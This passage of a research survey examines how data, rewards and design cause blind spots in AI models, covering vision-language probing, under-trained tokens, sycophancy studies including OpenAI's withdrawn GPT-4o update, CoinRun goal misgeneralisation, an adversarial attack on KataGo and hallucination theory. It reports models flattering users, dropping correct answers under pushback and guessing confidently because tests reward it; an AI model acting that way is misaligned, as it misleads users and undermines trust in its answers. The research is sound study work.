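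Other studies disagree about where the loss occurs. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) placed probes at several points in VLMs. On the objects in a standard set of photographs, probes on BLIP-2 scored 98.0 at the encoder, 99.0 after the adapter and 57.6 on the vectors for the response, while the model's written answers scored 38.0. For a related model, InstructBLIP, the probes still scored 95.0 at the response, while the written answers scored 70.0. The study attributes errors in counting and in naming fine-grained categories to the language model. But it found that encoders captured the arrangement of objects poorly, which seems to contradict *Readout Blindness*. The two studies read the encoders differently, and a method that uses explicit patch positions could recover an arrangement that an ordinary probe misses.

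Fine-tuning can also remove information. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) compared the encoder in LLaVA-OneVision with the original SigLIP encoder and found less visual information in the fine-tuned one. Fu and colleagues' main experiment couldn't have found such a loss, because their encoders were frozen. The language model isn't always the weak part, either. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), Takishita, Gala and colleagues weakened the visual vectors in three VLMs, and the language model largely made up for the loss.

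VLMs may be more likely to leave visual information unused when it has no name, such as the exact bend of an unfamiliar outline. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested VLMs on matching objects, shapes and faces across pictures. The models' answers fell much further short of what their internal vectors supported when the things being matched had no names, even when the vectors were good enough for the task. This fits the training explanation, since captions mostly teach a model to connect pictures with words.

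Some unused information can be recovered without retraining the model. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that highlighting the part of an image that a model's deeper layers already attended to made its answers more accurate, in four families of vision-language models. In those cases, at least part of the failure was in eliciting information the model already had.

### Is the encoder's design to blame?

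Alam, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* that much of VLMs' weakness in spatial reasoning comes from their encoders and the way they handle position. A typical VLM treats the patches of a picture as one long line, so a patch and the one directly below it can be far apart in the sequence. The researchers compared versions of LLaVA-1.5 with four different encoders, training each combined model on the same data. They also tested each encoder with 2D-RoPE, which marks a patch's row and column instead of its place in the line.

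| Encoder | Spatial relations (VSR) | With 2D-RoPE | Counting (CountBenchQA) | With 2D-RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.8% | 57.2% | 46.8% | 29.0% |
| SigLIP | 54.9% | 57.7% | 58.1% | 48.3% |
| SigLIP2 | 52.7% | 56.5% | 53.2% | 40.2% |
| AIMv2 | 56.2% | 60.3% | 73.9% | 71.9% |

The position change is the cleaner test of design. With every encoder, it raised scores on spatial relations by one to four points but lowered counting scores, by as much as 18 points with CLIP. A lack of row and column information therefore seems to explain only a little of the spatial weakness, at least in models this size.

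Changing the encoder made a bigger difference to counting, where AIMv2 beat CLIP by 27 points. AIMv2 learned by predicting image patches and text, while CLIP learned by matching whole pictures to captions, so the objective could explain the gain. But the encoders also trained on different data, and Alam, Krishna Murali and colleagues suggest that the captions written for AIMv2's training helped it count. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the objective and how much from the data. CLIP, the older encoder, still had the highest score among these versions on three of the seven spatial and counting tests.

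All the versions scored far below Qwen2.5-VL, which got 89.1% on both tests in the table. Qwen2.5-VL differs from them in its data, encoder, language model and treatment of position, so we can't tell from its lead what causes the failures. But its scores show that these failures aren't inevitable in a VLM of about this size.

To separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data, researchers would have to train two encoders with the same architecture on the same pictures and captions, one by matching pictures to captions and the other by predicting image patches. They would then need to train a third encoder on different captions.

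### Failing to see or failing to know

Some questions about a picture require knowledge as well as sight. To say where an insect comes from, a model has to recognise the species and then recall its range. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used a series of tests to sort errors on such questions. They used 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals. They had already removed any question that at least one of their four open VLMs could answer when given a blank white image.

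For each question, the researchers first asked the model whether the picture showed the right person, place or species, then repeated the check with three wrong names. A model passed only if it answered yes to the right name and no to all three wrong ones, which random guessing would achieve one time in 16. If it passed but got the original question wrong, the researchers asked again with the name in the question. A correct answer meant the model had learned the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture alone. If the answer was wrong again, the researchers counted the fact as unknown to the model.

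| Outcome, range across the four VLMs | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't recognise the subject | 9–23% | 6–26% |
| Recognised it, but needed the name to recall the fact | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Recognised it, but failed even with the name | 37–38% | 51–64% |

Failures of knowledge were therefore more common than failures of perception. But the models may have encoded some of the facts counted as "unknown". Calderon and colleagues found, with text, that models can encode a fact and still fail to give it when asked directly.

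The middle row is the clearest case of unused information. According to *Too Late to Recall*, by Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, a model answering these questions must first identify the subject from the picture and then retrieve the fact. If it identifies the subject only in its later layers, it may already have passed the layers that would retrieve the fact. Asking the model to name the subject before answering helps, which fits this account.

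Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained probes to predict the type of failure before the model wrote anything. They scored the probes with a measure on which a random guess gets roughly the percentage of examples in the target class, so each score means little without its baseline:

| What the probe had to predict | Best average score | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognised the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
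| Whether the image was degraded or the subject unknown | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the model would answer correctly | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether the fact was unknown or just not recalled | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The 97.0 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the degraded images had added blur, noise and compression, while the images of unknown subjects were clean. A probe could separate them by detecting blur, without any information about what the model recognised. The probes barely beat guessing on the last row, which matters most for choosing a repair. Asking the question again with the subject's name in it is a much better test than the probe.

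The researchers then used the probes to choose a repair for each question, such as restoring the image or supplying a fact, and had GPT-5 carry it out. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. In most cases, facts from GPT-5 contributed more to the gain than any other kind of repair. Supplying such facts for every question might also have raised accuracy a great deal, so the gain doesn't show how much the diagnosis contributed.

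### Tokens that models hardly saw

Under-trained tokens are an unusually clear case of missing data. A developer builds a model's vocabulary before training the model, often from different text. A string that is common in the vocabulary text can become a token but hardly appear in the training text, as happened with "SolidGoldMagikarp". When such a token appears in a prompt, the model may misread it, invent something or produce garbled text.

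In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found these tokens by examining the models' weights. A language model has an input vector of weights for each token in its vocabulary. In most models, training adjusts this vector only when the token appears in the text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every training step, so the vector of a token that never appears shrinks towards zero. A very short vector is therefore a sign that the token rarely or never appeared in the training text.

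This sign doesn't work for models that use the same vectors for input and output. At each step, training makes every token except the correct one less likely, so the vectors of tokens that are never correct all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo therefore averaged the vectors of tokens known to be unused and measured each token's cosine distance from that average. A distance near 0 means the token's vector points in nearly the same direction as the average, which suggests the token is unused.

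They then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each model with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1%. Severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a model's vocabulary.

Because OLMo's training data is public, the signs in the weights could be checked against how often each token appeared in training. They closely tracked that frequency, from tokens the model never saw to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens, and 191 failed. Of those, 175 were among the 993 tokens that looked most suspicious based on the weights. The failure rate was 18% among the suspicious tokens and about 0.03% among the rest.

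Comparing models with the same vocabulary gives better evidence that the data are the cause. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B built its vocabulary from the same text they trained it on, and only 10 of its tokens failed. OLMo 7B uses that vocabulary but was trained on different text, and 178 tokens failed in the same standard check of the top 2% of tokens. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, because Pythia 6.7B, a close relative of GPT-NeoX, had only 14 failures. The token "SolidGoldMagikarp" also failed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three use the same vocabulary.

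Few other blind spots meet so many of the conditions for a causal claim. Researchers can count exact occurrences of a token, which they can't do for a concept such as "left of". They can also predict the failures from the weights before testing the model. Task difficulty can't explain the failures, because the model only has to repeat a string and it repeats ordinary tokens without trouble. The evidence still lacks a retraining experiment that adds text containing one of these tokens and checks that the failure disappears. The system's design also contributes, since a model that read raw bytes instead of tokens couldn't have this particular gap.

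It is not clear whether the leading models of 2026 still have under-trained tokens. The newest models Land and Bartolo tested were from 2024, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's new vocabulary fixed some old failures but introduced others, such as failures on phrases from Chinese advertisements. Some suspicious tokens from Claude 2's vocabulary caused problems in Claude 2.1 but not in Claude 3. Any developer who builds a vocabulary from one body of text and trains on another can recreate the problem. Developers can prevent it with little effort by using representative text and checking the weights after a small training run. Outsiders can run the same check on any model with open weights, but they can only ask a closed model to repeat suspicious strings.

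## How rewards and training environments shape failures

A model fails on an under-trained token because its training text hardly ever contained that token. Rewards can cause blind spots even when the model receives all the relevant information, because the model learns from them only what affects its score.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training with rewards, makes this easy to see. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program or another model scores each one. The method then calculates each answer's advantage:

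A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all the answers to that question. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model looks at an ordinary dog and answers "four" three times and "five" once. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so μ is 0.75 and σ is 0.43. Each "four" has an advantage of 0.58, however the model reached it. If all the answers are right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. (Developers add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.)

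Training can change even behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. A model's abilities share the same weights, so rewarding one can accidentally alter another.

### Comparing stages and comparing rewards

Some researchers study these effects by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before and after each stage of training. The comparison shows when a failure appeared, but not whether the reward caused it, because a new stage usually also brings new prompts, new example answers and a new training method.

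Other researchers retrain a model, as in the data experiments described earlier, but keep the prompts the same and change only the reward. This isolates the effect of the reward but costs more. Both designs mostly use small open models because companies rarely release their checkpoints or rewards.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should correct them. It counts as a blind spot when the model can answer a question correctly on its own but gives a wrong answer because the user suggested it.

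*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found this behaviour in five leading assistants of the time. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's wrong suggestion lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

To see whether human feedback was responsible, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also preferred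 truthful answers, other things being equal.

Developers often train a preference model on such choices and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on answers about common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

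The researchers also had a sycophantic model write 4,096 answers to each misconception and kept the one the preference model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers kept were still sycophantic. An ideal scorer that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%. Both scorers chose from the same answers, so the difference came from the scoring. Selecting answers with the preference model reduced sycophancy overall, but by much less than it could have.

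Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made an important refinement. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so they separated valid claims from invalid or disputed ones. They examined HH-RLHF and two newer collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the alternative did, minus how often it agreed less:

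| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Disputed factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People's preference for agreement was weak overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where users strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Community Alignment showed a slight preference against agreeing with such claims, so the preference depends on who is judging, what they are judging and what instructions they receive.

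A model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims might learn to agree even when the user is wrong. The study measured the preference data but didn't train a model on it, so it can't show whether this happens.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model much more sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

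OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings may be especially likely to favour agreement, because users are judging responses to their own beliefs. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, by contrast, crowdworkers judged answers to misconceptions that they didn't necessarily hold.

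The tests OpenAI required for a launch missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users went well, as expected if people liked the sycophantic answers. OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly wrong.

The episode makes it plausible that a reward can cause sycophancy in a widely used model, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thought several changes might have contributed. Nobody outside the company can repeat the training with only the ratings removed.

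### When sycophancy appears during training

If preference training were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply at that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open models whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage. They measured how often the models abandoned a correct answer after pushback, agreed with a user's opinion, or gave advice that spared the user's feelings:

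| Sycophancy score (%) | After pretraining | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback: OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions: OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
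| Advice: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice: OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

On opinions, a score of 50% would mean the model agreed and disagreed equally often. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increases on advice came before preference training, when the models learned from demonstrations of good answers.

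Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal vectors that distinguished sycophantic from other answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of demonstrations. The models had seen 7 to 43 times as many demonstrations as preference examples. This evidence is suggestive rather than causal. However, preferred answers did activate the direction more than rejected ones. Adding the direction to OLMo 3's vectors barely increased its sycophancy, so the measure may be less reliable for that model.

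Preference training could still be an indirect cause, because many of the demonstrations came from other models that had already been through it. Searching the demonstrations for obvious flattery might not reveal this. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes models that became more sycophantic after training on pairs of answers with almost no overt sycophancy. The preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). The trained models seem to have picked up the tendency from the models that wrote the answers, through small differences spread across many examples. If demonstrations can transmit sycophancy in the same way, counting agreeable answers would be a poor way to predict which data cause it.

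### Influence and firmness

A model may also change its answer less often because it holds the answer more firmly, not because the user influences it less. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated the two by measuring the gap between the model's own answer, a, and the answer the user suggests, x:

gap = log p(a) − log p(x)

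The push is how much the suggestion reduces this gap. Suppose a pretrained model gives its own answer a probability of 50% and the suggested one 25%. The gap is log(0.50/0.25), or 0.69, so a push of 1 changes the answer. If post-training raises the model's own answer to 96% and lowers the suggested one to 2%, the gap becomes 3.87. The same push no longer changes the answer, although the suggestion influences the model just as much.

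The researchers tested 13 checkpoints from five families of models on multiple-choice questions. They put a suggestion before each question and varied who made it and how confidently. Every pretrained model already gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. The researchers also made ten comparisons between suggestions, repeated across families and datasets. In 196 of 200 cases, the suggestion that had more influence on the pretrained model also had more influence on the final model. Pretraining is therefore the likely source of this deference. A model learning to predict text would do better if it treated a professor's statement as a clue to what comes next.

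Mentioning an option without claiming it was right had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of the influence had nothing to do with trust.

The tendency to abandon an answer when challenged had a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model abandoned its answers more often than its pretrained version did, even when comparing answers held equally firmly. The final models abandoned loosely held answers more than half the time. This tendency was already present after training on demonstrations. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but in OLMo 2 it increased at each stage.

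This seems to conflict with the pushback results in the table above, where the pretrained models gave way most often. But Yang and colleagues used increasingly strong rebuttals that eventually included reasons and citations, while Yao and colleagues used an objection with no argument. A pretrained model might treat a citation as evidence and ignore a bare objection. The studies also scored answers differently, so this explanation needs a direct test.

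Some sycophancy comes from pretraining, some from demonstrations and some from later stages, and neither study supports blaming preference rewards for all of it. Yao and colleagues mainly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so their results may not hold for larger models that reason before answering.

### Changing only the reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested more directly whether a reward can increase sycophancy. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with another language model scoring its answers against written criteria for a value such as supportiveness or empathy. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy with criteria that favoured the value and another with criteria that favoured its opposite.

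Some criteria for harmless-sounding values explicitly rewarded sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony, for example, favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Another language model had written these criteria from a request that didn't mention sycophancy. After OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* likewise noted that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects.

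After 1,000 training steps, the models inappropriately agreed with users in 39.9% of cases when the criteria favoured the value and 36.9% when they favoured its opposite. This difference had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps to 3 points, and it went in the same direction for all 20 values. If the reward had no effect, the chance of all 20 differences going that way would be about one in a million.

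The reward clearly caused some sycophancy, but three points is small compared with the 37.9% rate under a neutral judge. The researchers also chose values that were likely to produce the effect. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a badly written reward can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often developers write such rewards.

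### Sycophancy in newer commercial models

The same study tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. Their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, so current training methods don't inevitably produce sycophancy.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by seven points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. The weights stayed the same, so the change in the prompt caused these increases, though training presumably determines how sensitive each model is to a profile. The profiles and questions were artificial, and the results don't show how often the models agree inappropriately in ordinary use.

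Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models respond very differently when a user asks a question instead of making an assertion, and a warning that researchers often rely on automated judges without checking them against people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked theirs, and it matched experts' decisions on 92.9% of 99 test items.

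### The coin at the end of the level

A model can also learn the wrong behaviour from a reward that correctly describes what the developer wants. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to avoid obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. They rewarded the networks only for getting the coin, which was at the far right of every training level.

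Let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels, a player that earned one would also have earned the other, so

R = R′

for every game the network played. More training on the same levels couldn't have taught it which one the researchers meant.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the network still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal. "Goal" here describes the network's behaviour and doesn't imply that it wanted anything.

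A sycophantic model can earn a high score because its reward is flawed, so the reward should be improved. The CoinRun network has a correct reward but scores poorly when the coin moves, so it should be trained on more varied levels.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the network on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The network got the coin in 59.1% of them, only slightly more often than a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right, which got it 55.5% of the time just by running into it. The network's small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters. In one level, its character kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the character.

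Varying the coin's position fixes much of the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results, and doing so more often helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of a training level, and the network learned to find coins anywhere.

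These experiments are good evidence for the training explanation. The researchers knew what the training lacked because they had removed it, and restoring a little of it reduced the failure. The layouts of the training levels already varied a great deal, but that didn't prevent the failure because the coin's position relative to the end of the level stayed the same.

A little variety in training isn't always enough. In a maze game where the network played a mouse looking for cheese, Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, then let it appear in a steadily larger area around that corner. The results improved as the area grew, but the network kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large.

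We also can't predict from the training data what a network will do when several goals fit that data equally well. In another maze, the researchers rewarded a network for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network's design or the way it learned.

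Even two parts of the same system can learn different things from the same levels and the same reward. The CoinRun network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future rewards. The estimates were highest when the character was touching the wall at the end of the level, and having a coin there made no clear difference. But when the researchers let the character pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials where it got that far. The part that estimated rewards had learned something like "reach the wall", while the part that chose actions had learned something like "go right". This counts against the strong version of the training explanation, because one gap in training led to two different failures.

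### Unusual positions in Go

The same problem appears in Go programs that play better than any person. KataGo, the strongest open program, learns mainly through self-play, or playing against copies of itself. It is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its developers want, but it practises only in the kinds of position that its own play produces. If a certain kind of position never comes up in those games, KataGo loses no reward for handling it badly.

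*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that Wang and colleagues searched for a way to exploit KataGo and found a strategy that beat it in 97% of games. The weakness involves cyclic positions, in which a group of stones forms a loop. KataGo's high rating against normal opponents had not revealed it.

KataGo's weakness in cyclic positions may come from its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small areas and might handle a large loop badly. The 2024 study replaced this network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The new version also became superhuman, although it took longer to train and was weaker with the same amount of computation during a game. In separate work, a network that combined the two designs was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to cyclic positions.

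The partial improvement suggests that architecture is one cause of the weakness but not the only one. Self-play is an obvious candidate for another cause because the programs share it, but they also share other parts of their training that could be responsible instead.

A more direct test is adversarial training, which adds positions or games from an attack to the training data. If the program then resists that attack, the missing positions were at least part of the cause. The developer also has to train a new attacker against the repaired program. If the new attacker wins with a different kind of loop, the program has learned to handle particular positions rather than loops in general, as with the narrow repairs described earlier. Another option is to change how the program finds opponents, and the 2024 study suggests that other ways of training against multiple players may be more robust.

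### Do models improve fastest where answers are easy to check?

A popular claim in 2025 and 2026 is that models advance fastest on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The measurements are less clear than the reasons to expect this. A program can score millions of answers quickly and consistently, while people are slow and may prefer an answer that agrees with them. Developers can therefore give a model much more rewarded practice on checkable tasks.

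The results described earlier only partly fit the claim. Models improved very quickly on the ARC-AGI games, which are scored automatically, but counting objects remained difficult in the first half of 2026 even though it also has a definite answer. Newer models also did better on Rosenberg and colleagues' sensory and emotional questions, even though no program could check the answers.

"Checkable" can mean different things, which is part of the difficulty. A program can test code by running it, but it can't check a count of the dogs in a photograph unless someone has already counted them. A task may also be easy to check even if no developer has rewarded a model for doing it. The claim is about the tasks that developers rewarded, and they seldom publish a list of those tasks for commercial models.

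Two other factors could make the pattern look stronger than it is. Companies have commercial reasons to improve coding, so they may spend more on every part of coding training, not just on rewards. Progress is also easier to see on checkable tasks. If a model becomes better at comforting people or writing essays, there may be no reliable score to show it.

Yang and colleagues' checkpoints provide a little direct evidence of how checkable rewards affect other behaviour. The final training stage of both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used such rewards. During this stage, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, its largest increase on that test at any stage. Tülu 3's agreement rose by only 1.5 points, and OLMo 3's sycophancy when giving advice fell slightly.

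A reward for correct answers may therefore have increased a kind of sycophancy that it didn't measure. Only one of the two models changed much, so it's too early to call this a general effect. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the final stage was responsible, or whether the models improved faster on checkable tasks.

Training on demonstrations can also make abilities uneven, as it did in Alam's board games, so current models' uneven abilities are not by themselves evidence that checkable rewards are the cause.

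A fair test would compare pairs of abilities that are similarly difficult and useful but differ in how easy they are to check. For example, a program can check whether code passes its tests, but people have to judge how easy the code is to understand. A developer could train one copy of a model with rewards for passing the tests and another with rewards based on people's judgements, using the same problems and the same amount of computation. Measuring both abilities in both copies, with judges who don't know which copy wrote the code, would show how much each reward improves the ability it is based on and how it affects the other.

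## What theory says more data can and cannot fix

A developer deciding whether to collect more data to fix a failure needs to know if any amount would be enough. Mathematical results can answer this when their assumptions hold, whereas experiments cover only the amounts that someone has tried. Some results concern what the training data contain, and others concern how a model reads its input and computes an answer.

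### Facts that appear only once

The best-developed results are about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that pretraining can cause a model to hallucinate even if the training data contain no errors. Their proof covers arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. Birthdays are arbitrary because knowing a million of them doesn't help with the next one. The proof doesn't cover sums, since a model can learn the rule for addition.

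The argument starts from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose 10% of the birthday statements in a training set are about people whose birthdays are mentioned only once. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 10% chance that the rest of the data didn't contain that person's birthday. A newly collected statement is much like the removed one, so about 10% of new statements would give birthdays that the data lack.

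A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because a model that gives some group of statements too much probability can lower its loss by giving them less. A calibrated model therefore puts roughly 10% of its probability for birthday statements on birthdays that weren't in its training data. It can't determine the right date for these, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong, so nearly all of these statements are false.

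Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that give the only answer in the data to their question. m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and that each question has one right answer, drawn at random and always written the same way. It also assumes that questions come up as often in use as in training.

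Suppose a training set contains the birthdays of 50 million people. For 10 million of them (20%), the birthday appears once. The other 40 million birthdays appear 90 million times in total, so N is 100 million and s is 10 million/100 million, or 10%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the next two terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a false date in at least 8% of its answers.

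The bound is 8% rather than nearly 20% because s is a share of the statements, not of the people. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. This follows from the theorem only if the 20% is a share of all the birthday statements.

### Would more data help?

More data lowers the bound if it repeats facts that appeared only once. But a larger collection also adds new people who are mentioned only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows, so collecting more of the same kind of text may not lower the error rate.

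Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by changing the data. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models produced rose from about 0% to about 50%. The 50% figure is consistent with the bound because the models also became less calibrated.

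They then repeated a small part of the training data, sometimes only 5%, to make the models overconfident about facts they had seen. This cut false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The method also helped significantly in six of eight set-ups with fine-tuned language models. Changing how often facts appeared therefore changed the errors, as we would expect if the errors come from training, although the repetition added none of the missing facts. The published paper lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers, so a test by a more independent group would be useful.

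Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, also proved that if a model puts some probability on statements that weren't in its training data, more data alone can't bring its rate of false statements to zero. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays, but a model that has learned addition can correctly answer sums it hasn't seen.

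The theory also implies that scarce data can't explain some false statements, such as invented references. Academic papers are usually mentioned many times, on their authors' websites and in other papers, so the bound gives little reason to expect models to invent references, yet they have been notorious for doing so. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database. If so, letting the model search a database would help more than adding copies of the references to its training data.

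### Tests that reward guessing

The bound applies to pretrained models, and post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training hasn't ended false statements because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten widely used tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only a little.

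They propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would then expect to score 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should abstain. Without the penalty, it would expect to score 0.6.

A later version of the argument, published in *Nature* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, includes an experiment with 4,326 factual questions. They had each of four models answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. The table compares ordinary accuracy with a net score that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers:

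| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Net score | Net score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the check improved every model's score, even with no penalty for errors. The comparison without a penalty is less clear-cut, because in that case the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

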